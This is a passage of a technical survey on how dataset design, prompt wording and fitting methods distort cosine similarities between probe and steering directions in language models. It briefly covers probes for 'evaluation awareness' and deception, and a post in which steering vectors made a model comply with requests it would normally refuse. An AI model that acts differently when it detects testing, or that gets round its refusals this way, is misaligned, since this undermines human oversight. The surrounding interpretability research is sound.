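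## Can the design of the datasets produce the alignment?

A difference-in-means direction includes everything that differs on average between the two classes of prompt, whether or not the researcher intended it. If the true statements in a dataset tend to be longer than the false ones, the "truth" direction is partly a length direction. If a second dataset has the same flaw, the two directions will be similar because both include length. Shuffling the labels or adding more prompts cannot expose this, because the two classes really do differ in length.

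A short derivation shows how much similarity such a flaw can produce. Write the directions for tasks A and B as s + p_A and s + p_B, where s is the unintended difference that the datasets share, and p_A and p_B are specific to each task. If all three vectors are at right angles and the specific parts both have length |p|, the cosine is

|s|² / (|s|² + |p|²),

which is the fraction of each direction's squared length that comes from s. If s is twice as long as the specific parts, the cosine is 0.8, even though the two concepts have nothing in common.

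### One neutral class for every concept

Researchers often subtract the same neutral class from several concepts. Noise in the neutral mean can align the directions, as shown above, but so can the mean itself. Let a and b be the mean activations for two concepts and n the mean for the neutral prompts. The dot product of the two directions is

(a − n) · (b − n) = a · b − a · n − b · n + n · n.

If the three means are mutually orthogonal and all have length L, the first three terms are zero and the last is L². Each direction has squared length 2L², so the cosine is 0.5. All of this similarity comes from subtracting the same mean from the other two.

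The means don't have to be orthogonal for this to happen. Any three class means that are equally far apart form an equilateral triangle, and the angle at the neutral corner is 60 degrees, which again gives 0.5. More generally, by the law of cosines,

cos = (d_A² + d_B² − d_AB²) / (2 d_A d_B),

where d_A and d_B are the distances from the neutral mean to the two concept means, and d_AB is the distance between the concepts. Suppose someone compares angry and joyful diary entries with neutral sentences from an encyclopaedia (an invented example). If both kinds of diary entry are twice as far from the encyclopaedia as from each other, the cosine is 0.875, and much of that may reflect the style of diaries.

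Splitting the data does not remove the similarity that comes from a shared neutral class. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which built directions for 1,036 concepts, measured the similarity between concepts across separate halves of the stories. This guards against shared sampling noise, but two halves of one neutral set have nearly the same mean, so sharing that set would still align the directions.

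### A calibration with moral concepts

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much the comparison class matters. It used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a logistic probe at every layer of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

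At layer 7, the six probe directions had a mean cosine of 0.26, with individual cosines ranging from 0.19 to 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson built two more sets of probes to test whether any six concepts would look this similar. One set covered sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, with the same number of pairs and matched twins. The other compared six non-moral concepts with a single pool of 40 neutral statements.

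| Set of six directions | Mean cosine when resampling the data | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral concepts, matched twins | 0.013 | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| Moral foundations, matched twins | 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| Non-moral concepts, one shared neutral pool | 0.53 | 0.51 to 0.55 |

The moral figure is slightly below 0.26 here because resampling adds noise. All six non-moral probes with matched twins reached perfect accuracy at their best layer, so a failure to learn does not explain their near-zero cosines. A researcher who saw only the 0.53 figure could easily have inferred that all six non-moral concepts share a mechanism, when the likely cause is the shared pool.

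The 0.53 is close to the 0.5 in the derivation, but the agreement may be partly luck. The derivation is about differences in means, whereas Reblitz-Richardson compared probe weights, and for the same foundation the two had a cosine of only about 0.7. The choice also affects the main result. At the first layer, the mean cosine between moral foundations was 0.41 using mean differences and 0.22 using probe weights. The calibration used probe weights, so it provides no baseline for the 0.41.

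When the datasets use matched twins and the directions come from probe weights, the moral directions clearly share something that the six non-moral ones lack. The shared part could be emotional tone rather than morality, because sentences about cruelty or betrayal are emotive and their neutral twins are not. The non-moral set has only one emotive concept, sentiment, so it can't show whether emotive concepts share a component of their own. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study leaves this open and names the missing control, a set of non-moral emotive contrasts with matched twins.

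The attempt to replicate the result on other data is less convincing. Reblitz-Richardson ran five published scenarios per foundation through the larger OLMo-2 7B and computed mean differences from a shared neutral baseline. The mean cosine between different foundations was 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer. Reblitz-Richardson attributes these high values to the small sample and counts only their positive sign as a replication. But a shared baseline tends to make cosines positive whatever the scenarios are about. Directions for the same foundation from the two datasets had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, well below the average between different foundations within either dataset. Noise from the small sample lowers the cosines across datasets, and the shared baseline probably raises those within a dataset, but the gap suggests that the dataset contributes a great deal to each direction.

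Researchers sometimes also report that one principal component accounts for most of the variation among their directions. Reblitz-Richardson points out that this is not separate evidence. For k unit vectors whose pairwise cosines are nearly equal and average c, the leading component's share is (1 + (k − 1)c)/k, which depends only on k and the average cosine. When the cosines are unequal, this formula gives the minimum share.

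The emotion directions in the speech model discussed above all use the same neutral class. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* reports that the leading component of four such directions accounts for 61 to 64 percent of their total squared length. By the formula, their average cosine is at most about 0.5, which a shared neutral class could produce by itself. The differences between pairs, such as the low cosines for sadness, are more informative than the average.

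Removing the common component afterwards is a poor remedy, partly because the removal itself can produce negative cosines. If k directions have equal cosines, removing their common component always leaves cosines of −1/(k − 1), or −0.33 for four directions. When *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* removed the common component, the cosine between anger and happiness went from 0.69 to −0.56. This change does not show that the model represents them as opposites. The removed component can also include part of what the researcher wanted to study.

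### The wording around the task

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) isolates the effect of prompt wording on probes for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of being tested. Researchers commonly look for it with a difference-in-means direction between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings, or wrappers, of each kind and paired each test wrapper with each ordinary-use wrapper, which gave 36 directions per model. The task text inside the wrappers was byte-identical. The ten models came from four families and had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

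Two directions from the same wrapper had a mean cosine of 0.9995, even though they came from separate halves of the task items, compared with 0.375 for two directions from different wrappers. Using only the last token gave similar values, 0.98 and 0.35, so the difference was not caused by averaging activations over all the tokens in a prompt, which gives long wrappers more weight.

Noël also split up the variance of the directions and found that all wrappers shared 27.3 percent of it, while 39.9 percent was specific to the test framing and 31.5 percent to the deployment framing. If the directions have similar lengths, these shares imply that each direction should have a cosine of about 0.67 with the five others that have the same test framing, about 0.59 with the five that have the same deployment framing, and about 0.27 with the remaining 25. The average over all 35 is 0.375, exactly as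 measured. Sharing one side of the contrast therefore more than doubles the predicted cosine, although the concept is nominally the same throughout.

The wrappers differ in content as well as style. One test framing describes human supervisors watching the session, while others involve a benchmark or a leaderboard, and a model could reasonably represent these situations differently. The 0.27 therefore doesn't show that wording alone moves the direction so far, but it does show that "a prompt that announces a test" doesn't specify a single direction. The choice of wrapper also affects conclusions about models. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the usual awareness score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wrapper.

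Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher asks whether a model uses the same representation of being tested when it writes code and when it answers medical questions. If both tasks use the same wrapper, the cosine between the probe directions will probably be close to 1, because the wrapper is the only difference between the classes in both tasks. With unrelated wrappers, the cosine might be 0.3 even if the model treats the two tasks identically.

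Text that appears in both classes is less of a problem, because any constant shift it causes cancels, like the common offset. But it can still change how the model represents the concept. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that adding the same instruction, which asked the model to judge correctness, to both true and false statements significantly changed the directions of the truth probes.

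Like a shared template, a shared property of the sentences in two datasets can make their probe directions similar. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4, these probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 they misclassified almost all negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". This problem disappeared in the middle layers. In layers 4 to 10, the probes may have detected whether the city and the country belong together, which makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false. Two datasets that contain only affirmative sentences could therefore produce closely aligned directions that both fail on negated sentences.

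If a method does not subtract one class from another, the effects of prompt format remain in its vectors. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of attention heads that help a model infer a task from examples in its prompt. They tested seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals, in each of three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had a mean cosine of 0.90, while the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal. An offset common to all prompts can't explain this, because it would have raised both cosines. These vectors are not probe directions, but the experiment shows that format can affect a cosine much more than concept does.

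### Answer tokens

Many contrastive datasets use prompts that end in an answer, and the resulting direction can partly encode that answer. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built directions for how Llama 2 13B perceives its user, such as altruistic or selfish. They turned statements about the user into yes-or-no questions and compared activations after the two answers. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for some directions and "No" for others. The directions built to predict "Yes" were more similar to one another than those built to predict "No", regardless of what the personas meant. The effect was strongest in the middle layers.

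Ghandeharioun and colleagues had randomised whether "Yes" was option A or option B, so the letters could not have caused this pattern. When they looked only at directions built to predict "Yes", they found that from the middle layers on, the personas that increased refusals separated from those that reduced them. The directions did carry meaning, but it was visible only when they held the answer constant. Even the directions for refusing and fulfilling requests were very similar in the early layers, and they became more similar again in the late ones. The researchers attribute the early similarity to shared vocabulary and the late similarity to the common answer, "Yes".

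The position of the answer matters too. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) built steering vectors from the same datasets with several types of prompt, some already including the answer. Cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, with the most similar prompts giving 0.61 to 0.86. One explanation the paper offers is that choosing an answer requires different computations from continuing the text after it.

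Research on training gradients offers an analogy, although gradients and activations are in different spaces. A gradient here is the change to a model's weights that would make a particular answer more likely. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) rendered each of five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, lettered options and structured data. After a correction for noise, gradients had cosines of about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same class of format, and near zero between different classes of format in the same benchmark. This doesn't establish that probe directions behave the same way, but the same crossed design would work well for testing them.

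### Controls

Each of these design features suggests a way to test for it.

| Feature the tasks may share | Control | Sign that it caused the alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative class | Give each positive prompt its own matched twin | The cosine falls sharply |
| Template | Fit each task in several templates and compare tasks across them | The cosine is high only within a template |
| Answer token | Reverse which answer goes with the concept on one task | The cosine falls or becomes negative |
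| Length, vocabulary or tone | Balance them between the classes | The cosine falls once they are balanced |
| Unknown features | Build directions for unrelated concepts in the same way | The unrelated concepts have equally high cosines |

Matched twins work because most of what a prompt and its twin share cancels out. They can't remove a difference that appears in every pair, such as the emotional tone of moral sentences. The neutral twins also need to be checked for moral content, because Reblitz-Richardson reports that neutral sentences with some moral content raise the cosines between the directions for different moral foundations.

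Crossed templates need a suitable reference point, because a change of template lowers the cosine even within a single task. Suppose a researcher fits directions for tasks A and B in templates 1 and 2. If the effects of the two templates are unrelated, a fair measure is

cos(A₁, B₂) / √(cos(A₁, A₂) · cos(B₁, B₂)),

which resembles the correction that Kim and colleagues apply for noise. In an invented example, the tasks have a cosine of 0.9 within one template but 0.25 across templates, and each task has a cosine of 0.3 with itself across templates. The ratio is 0.83, so the part of the signal that survives a change of template is largely common to both tasks. If the cosine between tasks across templates were 0.03 instead, the ratio would be 0.1, and most of the original 0.9 would come from the template.

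Averaging over templates also helps. Given the variance shares Noël measured, two directions that are each built from six test framings and six deployment framings, with none in common, should have a cosine of about 0.7, compared with 0.27 for single framings. Very high stability within one template does not replace this averaging, since it may only mean that the template is rigid. In Noël's data, a single task item recovered a wrapper's direction at a cosine of 0.99, whereas one item gave 0.14 with another study's prompts, whose surface form varied.

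Reversing the answers tests for a token effect because it changes the sign of only one part of the direction. If c is the part due to the concept and t the part due to saying "Yes" rather than "No", the original direction is c + t and the reversed one is c − t, so their average is c. A dataset in which "Yes" is correct for half of the positive examples cancels t from the start, provided the token has the same effect in both halves.

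A classifier that sees only surface features can reveal a problem with a dataset before anyone fits a probe. Noël tested 400 prompts that other researchers had used to score directions for evaluation awareness, and a classifier based only on which words appeared separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993. The test prompts were mostly multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so words such as "choices" identified the class. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.595, so matching the lengths would not have fixed the dataset. When surface features are this informative, even successful transfer to a second dataset is weak evidence that a probe has found the concept.

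The set of unrelated concepts is the broadest control because it can catch features nobody thought of. It has to use the same template, kind of negative class, number of prompts, layer and fitting method as the tasks under study. Six concepts give only 15 pairs, compared with 190 for twenty concepts. Because the 15 pairs are few and share concepts, they give a rough idea of the usual cosine but a poor estimate of how rare a high one is.

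Grammar, tense and topic are much less alike than care, fairness and loyalty, so they are a weak comparison for a set of related concepts. A stricter comparison for the moral study could use descriptions of six kinds of misfortune in which nobody does wrong, such as storms, illnesses and lost luggage, and pair each with an uneventful version. If the directions for these misfortunes also had a mean cosine near 0.26, emotional tone would be enough to explain the moral result. That explanation would be much less plausible if the mean stayed near 0.013.

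## Does a task determine a single probe direction?

Even in a well-designed dataset, many different directions usually separate the classes about equally well. This is called probe degeneracy. The direction a researcher finds depends on the sample, the fitting method and its settings, so the cosine between two tasks' probe directions depends on them too.

### Why many directions fit the same data

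Suppose a dataset has n examples with activations h₁ to hₙ in d dimensions, and labels y₁ to yₙ equal to +1 or −1. A probe with weights w and offset b scores every example exactly right if

w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i.

These are n equations with d + 1 unknowns. If n is smaller than d + 1, the equations almost always have infinitely many solutions. With 500 examples and 4,096 dimensions, the solutions form a 3,597-dimensional family. This is true for any labels, so a probe can perfectly separate even randomly labeled examples.

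In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) planted hints to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions and trained probes to detect whether a model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. They had fewer training examples (about 260 to 1,100) than dimensions (2,560 to 4,096), and every probe separated its training data perfectly. On new questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the AUC for individual hints was only 0.61 to 0.70, even at the best layer.

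The perfect solutions can point in very different directions. If w is one solution and z is a vector perpendicular to every difference between training examples, adding z to w shifts all the scores by the same amount, which the offset can cancel. If z and z′ are two such vectors, perpendicular to w and to each other and each three times as long as w, then w + z and w + z′ both classify the training data perfectly, but the cosine between them is only 0.1.

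A quadratic penalty on the weights removes this freedom, because adding z makes the weight vector longer without improving the fit. The penalised solution uses only directions in which the training examples differ. But the examples in a new sample differ in other directions, so the probe direction still depends on the sample.

Even when examples are plentiful, different probe directions can work equally well if the model represents the same information more than once. In an invented two-dimensional example, both coordinates are +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. Any probe with weights (a, b) classifies perfectly if a + b > 0. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both meet this condition but are at right angles, and (3, −1) and (−1, 3) also meet it but have a cosine similarity of −0.6.

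With a quadratic penalty, the probe weights both copies equally, so its direction is (1, 1). Suppose the first copy is ten times as large, with values of +10 and −10. The penalised probe then points along (10, 1), because the penalty favours the axis where a small weight has a large effect. If the researcher first rescales each axis to unit variance, as is common, the penalised probe points along (1, 10) in the original units. The cosine between these two probes is 0.2, although they come from the same data and both classify every example correctly. A later component of the model might read only one of the copies, and neither probe would show which.

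### How well refitted probes agree

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) measured how much a probe's direction depends on its training sample. They trained ten logistic regressions to detect toxic responses by a small Gemma 3 model, each on a different set of 500 examples from the same distribution. The mean cosine between the probes was 0.25, with pairs ranging from about 0.17 to 0.33, in an activation space of more than a thousand dimensions. The probes still worked well, with AUCs of about 0.96 to 0.97 on a copy of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned without using the probes.

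Wehner and Fritz suggest that the fits may have reached different local minima. But logistic regression with a quadratic penalty has only one minimum for a given dataset, so if the fits converged, the differences must come from the samples. A random seed therefore matters for such a probe only if it changes the training data or the fitting stops before converging.

A simple model shows how a useful probe can have an unstable direction. Suppose the noise has variance σ² along every axis and each class has n/2 examples. The error in the difference of means then has a total variance of 4σ²d/n. If δ is the true difference, two directions fitted on separate samples have a typical cosine of

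|δ|² / (|δ|² + 4σ²d/n).

If activations have 4,096 dimensions (d) and the class means are 3.3 standard deviations apart (|δ| = 3.3σ), a probe along the true direction would have an AUC of 0.99. Probes fitted to separate samples of 500 examples (n) would each have an AUC of 0.88 on new data, but the cosine similarity between their directions would be only 0.25. Raising it to 0.9 would take about 13,500 examples per probe. Real activations vary more along some directions than others, which can widen the gap between accuracy and agreement. Errors along directions where activations hardly vary change the probe's direction but have little effect on its scores.

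*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* makes a similar comparison on mazes, using a puzzle-solving network. The network has two running states of 512 dimensions each, and updates one less often than the other. The study fitted probes for properties of individual maze cells with five random seeds and measured the cosine between probes for the same property.

| Property of the cell | Slow state: accuracy | Slow state: agreement | Fast state: accuracy | Fast state: agreement |
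|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the shortest path | 98.6% | 0.77 | 98.9% | 0.84 |
| Open but off that path | 98.5% | 0.47 | 98.4% | 0.85 |
| Corner on the path | 81.0% | 0.19 | 88.2% | 0.81 |
| Junction | 77.8% | 0.07 | 86.1% | 0.70 |
| Near the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 | 89.8% | 0.34 |
| Dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 | 89.5% | 0.22 |

The dead-end probes for the slow state were no more alike than random directions in this space, whose cosines average 0.035 in absolute value. Accuracy did not reliably predict agreement between probes. In the fast state, the dead-end probes were slightly more accurate than the corner probes, but their directions were much less stable.

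These figures need caution because the study does not give the share of cells in each class for these fits. If about 83 percent of the cells were not dead ends, a probe could reach 83 percent accuracy by always predicting "not a dead end". The directions would then be unstable because the probes had learned almost nothing, not because many good directions exist. Comparing each accuracy with the majority-class rate would distinguish these two explanations.

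### Different estimators look for different directions

Some estimators would give different directions even with unlimited data. The difference in means is δ, while logistic regression with little regularisation finds roughly Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance within the classes. Linear discriminant analysis computes Σ⁻¹δ directly. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that this has the same direction as δ when the noise has equal variance in all directions. A stronger quadratic penalty moves logistic regression towards δ, roughly as if a constant λ were added to every variance, giving (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix.

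Probe directions for the same task can be far apart. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose the mean difference is δ = (2, 1) and the noise has variance 1 on each axis, with a correlation of 0.9 between the axes.

| Estimator | Direction | Cosine with δ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.89 |
| Penalised discriminant, λ = 1 | (3.1, 0.2) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Linear discriminant | (1.1, −0.8) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

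The linear discriminant puts a negative weight on the second axis, even though the positive class has higher values there. The second axis contains little signal but nearly the same noise as the first, so subtracting it cancels noise and improves the classifier.

Neuroimaging researchers have the same problem when they interpret classifiers of brain recordings. Stefan Haufe and colleagues addressed it in 2014 by distinguishing patterns from filters. A pattern describes where a signal appears in the data, and a filter is the set of weights that best recovers the signal from the data. A sensor that records only background noise can have a large weight in the filter, because subtracting its reading removes that noise from another sensor's reading. A large weight therefore does not show that a sensor records the signal.

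In the example, δ is the pattern and Σ⁻¹δ is the filter. Multiplying a filter by the covariance recovers the pattern: Σ(1.1, −0.8) = (0.38, 0.19), which points along (2, 1). A researcher with an unregularised probe and a good estimate of the covariance can therefore convert one into the other.

The cosine between two tasks can differ greatly depending on whether a researcher compares their patterns or their filters. Suppose a second task has the same pattern as the first, (2, 1), but its prompts produce uncorrelated noise. Its filter is then also (2, 1), and the cosine between the two tasks' filters is only 0.46, while the cosine between their patterns is 1.

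Tasks with different patterns can also have similar filters. Suppose both tasks have the correlated noise, but the pattern is (1, 0) on one task and (0, −1) on the other, so the patterns are at right angles. The filters are (1, −0.9) and (0.9, −1), and their cosine is 0.99. Both point almost exactly along the direction with the least noise, so they are similar because the tasks share noise, not because they share a signal. With real activations, tasks that use similar prompts could easily share correlated noise like this.

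Whether to compare differences in means or filters depends on the question. The difference in means is closer to what the model's components add to the residual stream, although it also includes every other average difference between the classes. A filter is better for detection, but the model may not have any component that reads the residual stream with the same weights.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared logistic regression and difference-in-means directions for classification and steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes to distinguish high-stakes from low-stakes conversations, then tested them on a different dataset. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77, and the difference in means had an AUC of 0.74. They also added each direction to the activations for low-stakes conversations and asked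 the model whether the stakes were high. With step sizes matched to the gap between the classes, the difference in means moved the answer 72 percent of the way to the high-stakes level, and logistic regression moved it 12 percent.

The results for deception were similar, and in one test the logistic regression direction moved the model's answers the wrong way. A filter could do this, since adding (1.1, −0.8) in the example above lowers the value on the second axis, whereas the real signal raises it. But the pattern did not hold for sycophancy, where a difference in means was the best detector and a type of logistic regression was best at steering. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this partly to how they combined activations from different tokens. In most of their tests, steering had little effect on the text the model wrote, so the difference in means was mainly better at steering the model's judgements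 of existing text.

### Steering vectors for the same behaviour

Steering vectors also depend on the method used to find them. Nguyen and colleagues built four vectors to make a model mention the planted hint. The contrastive vector is the difference in means between real responses that mention the hint and those that do not. The synthetic vector is the same difference for responses written from a template. They found the other two by gradient descent, adjusting each vector to make chosen target responses more likely. One set of targets mentioned the specific hint, and the other used a general sentence about considering hints. The cosines below are for one hint on GPQA. Within each model, all four vectors are from the same layer.

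| Vectors compared | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and synthetic | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| The two optimised vectors | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Either mean difference and either optimised vector | −0.03 to 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour does not require a shared direction, but their evidence is incomplete. On Gemma-3 12B, all four vectors increased mentions of the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but the cosine similarities between the vectors come from GPQA. On GPQA, the contrastive vector's effect was 6 points with a margin of error of 9, so the vectors' effects may be similar there only because they are all small. A convincing test would need to show both the cosine similarities and a clear effect on the same questions.

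A shared method can also produce high cosines. At a middle layer, synthetic vectors for four different hints had mean cosines with one another of 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in the three models. In the two smaller models, changing the hint changed the direction much less than changing the method did, though the comparison is not exact because the cosines between methods come from earlier layers. The response template may account for much of the similarity between hints.

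*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) started with a vector that made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answer in Python code when added at layer 8. Jacob G-W then used gradient descent to find a perpendicular vector that produced nearly the same average activation at layer 16. Repeating this, with each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, gave 1,558 vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code. Later ones increasingly produced ordinary refusals or made the model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

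This does not mean that the model has 800 code directions of its own. The original vector had length 7, while the new ones needed to be much longer, about 20 according to a reader's comment. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to length 7, they stopped working. One explanation Jacob G-W considers is that the long vectors push the model into states it does not normally enter. A direct test would check whether the vectors are strongly present in the activations when the model writes code unprompted, but the post does not report one.

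Readers suggested other explanations in the comments, including that a single code direction could exist and each vector could contain a little of it. This is geometrically possible. The squared cosines between a fixed direction and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors could each have a cosine of up to 0.035 with the code direction. A vector of length 20 with that cosine would move the activation 0.7 units along the code direction. The original vector would move it equally far with a cosine of 0.1.

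But this explanation predicts that the average of several vectors should also work, because averaging keeps the effect they share and shrinks everything else. The average of the first 20 vectors produced a refusal instead of code. Another reader pointed out that the average of orthogonal vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves, so an average of 20 would have a length of only about 4.5. The shorter length could explain the failure if each vector works in its own way and needs its full length, but not if they all work through a single shared direction.

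A third explanation is that the layers in between are nonlinear and can turn orthogonal inputs into almost the same output. One reader tested this and found that different code vectors led to very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. This shows that directions can be orthogonal at one layer and have nearly the same effect a few layers later. However, the search was designed to find vectors with this effect, so the result is weak evidence about how the model normally represents code.

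### Correcting a cosine for noise

As the emotion directions showed, the agreement between refitted directions limits how high a cosine can be. A derivation gives the size of this effect. Let u and v be the directions that a method would find for tasks A and B with unlimited data, and let u + e and v + f be the directions it finds with the data available. If the errors e and f are independent, average to zero and are spread over many dimensions, the dot product of the estimates is close to u · v. The errors still make both estimates longer, so the observed cosine is roughly

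cos(u, v) · ρ_A · ρ_B,

where ρ_A = |u| / √(|u|² + |e|²) is the cosine between the estimate for task A and its own true direction, and ρ_B is the same for task B.

A researcher can't measure ρ_A directly, but can fit the same task twice on separate data. Both estimates then have the same true direction, so their cosine is r_A = ρ_A². This gives

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A · r_B).

The toxicity probes had a cosine of 0.25 with one another, so each has a cosine of about 0.5 with the task's true direction. If another task had the same true direction and equally noisy probes, the cosine between the two tasks' probes would also be about 0.25. A researcher might report this as weak similarity, even though the true directions are identical.

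Dividing the observed cosine by √(r_A · r_B) estimates the true cosine. This is the classical correction for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by measurement error, and it has the same form as the ratio for crossed templates above. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to correlations between steering effects, but not to cosines. The correction becomes unreliable when agreement is low. For two maze probes that each have an agreement of 0.06, the highest expected cosine is also 0.06, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

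Averaging several probes or using more data raises the agreement. Under the same assumptions, two averages of ten toxicity probes each would agree at about 0.77 instead of 0.25, as long as the two sets of ten used separate data. Probes fitted on two halves of a dataset therefore agree less than probes fitted on two full-sized samples would. If the halves agree at r, the full-sized samples should agree at about 2r/(1 + r), so 0.25 would become 0.40.

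The correction assumes that the errors are independent, and an impossible result, such as a cosine above 1, can show that they are not. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, three probes on Sudoku puzzles detected whether a cell's digit also appeared elsewhere in its row, its column or its box. In the final slow state, the three directions had a mean cosine of 0.95. But probes for the same target had a cosine of only 0.71 across seeds, so the corrected cosine would be 1.34.

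This is probably because the three probes in each seed learned from the same cells and so shared much of their error. The study interprets the high cosine as evidence that the probes decode a common violation direction. This may be right, since the three kinds of violation are closely related, but the 0.95 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Comparing the row probe from one seed with the column probe from another would be fairer, especially if the seeds used separate puzzles.

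The table shows how within-task agreement changes what a cosine means. The first three rows are invented examples, and the last is the Sudoku case.

| Agreement within each task | Cosine between tasks | Corrected cosine | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.28 | The directions really are different |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | The directions could be identical |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.94 | The directions are similar, but a shared bias could be the reason |
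| 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.34 | The errors are not independent |

The correction removes random error but not bias. If both tasks use the same template or estimator, refitting the probes on new examples will reproduce any bias this causes. High agreement between the refitted probes can then make a misleading cosine look more trustworthy, as it would for the prompt wrappers discussed above.

Researchers should therefore report the within-task agreement beside every cosine between tasks, fitting each probe on separate examples. Ideally they would report it twice, once changing only the examples and once also changing the template and estimator. Much lower agreement in the second case would mean that the direction depends heavily on how they measured it.

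## What does a high cosine predict about transfer and steering?

If noise, shared templates and unstable fits do not explain a high cosine between two probe directions, the cosine should predict other results. Researchers have tested two such predictions. The first is that a probe fitted on one task will also classify examples from the other. The second is that pushing the model along one task's direction will also change its behaviour on the other task. The first prediction holds very well if the cosine takes the test data into account, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

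### Weighting the directions by the test data

Ordinary cosine gives every direction in activation space equal weight. But if all of a task's examples have nearly the same value along some direction, a probe's weight there adds nearly the same amount to every score and has little effect on the ranking. Mahalanobis cosine similarity, the correlation between two probes' scores, corrects for this by replacing each dot product u · v in the ordinary cosine with uᵀΣv. Below, cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) compares a probe w_A trained on task A with a probe w_B trained on task B, and Σ is the covariance of the activations on task B, the test task. Swapping the training and test tasks can change both this measure and transfer, but it doesn't change ordinary cosine.

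The ordinary cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine can have opposite signs. In an invented example, probe A has weights (3, 1) and task B's own probe has weights (3, −1), so their ordinary cosine is 0.8. If task B's activations vary independently along the two axes, with variances 1 and 100, the Mahalanobis cosine is (9 − 100)/109, or about −0.83. Probe A would then rank task B's examples in almost the reverse order from task B's own probe.

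Ying and colleagues measured how well each cosine predicts transfer on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. They split each test dataset in half, trained the reference probe w_B and estimated Σ on one half, and measured the AUC of the probe from task A on the other. They then fitted a straight line relating AUC to cosine across all pairs of datasets within a domain. The table gives the share of variance in AUC that the line explains (R²).

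| Model and data | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

At three other layers of the largest model, the fit for the Mahalanobis cosine was between 0.96 and 0.99. This fit depends on using the full covariance matrix. When Ying and colleagues kept each coordinate's variance but ignored the correlations between coordinates, R² fell to 0.438 on truthfulness and 0.002 on the general tasks.

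### Why the weighted cosine tracks transfer

Ying and colleagues also prove that the relationship should be close to a straight line. Let δ be the difference between task B's class means and S the average covariance within its classes. The success of probe A on task B depends on its signal-to-noise ratio,

s = w_A · δ / √(w_AᵀSw_A),

which is the gap between the class means in probe A's scores, divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, then

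AUC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For the cosine, the proof takes the linear discriminant S⁻¹δ as task B's own probe. Multiplying this probe by S gives back δ, so w_AᵀSw_B = w_A · δ. In other words, the weighted dot product of any probe with task B's probe is the gap between task B's class means in that probe's scores. If the two classes are the same size, the total covariance is Σ = S + ¼δδᵀ, and substituting this into the definition gives

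cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)).

Here z is the signal-to-noise ratio of task B's own probe, which is the highest any linear probe can reach. As z grows, the formula approaches s/√(4 + s²). The table gives some values of this limit.

| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
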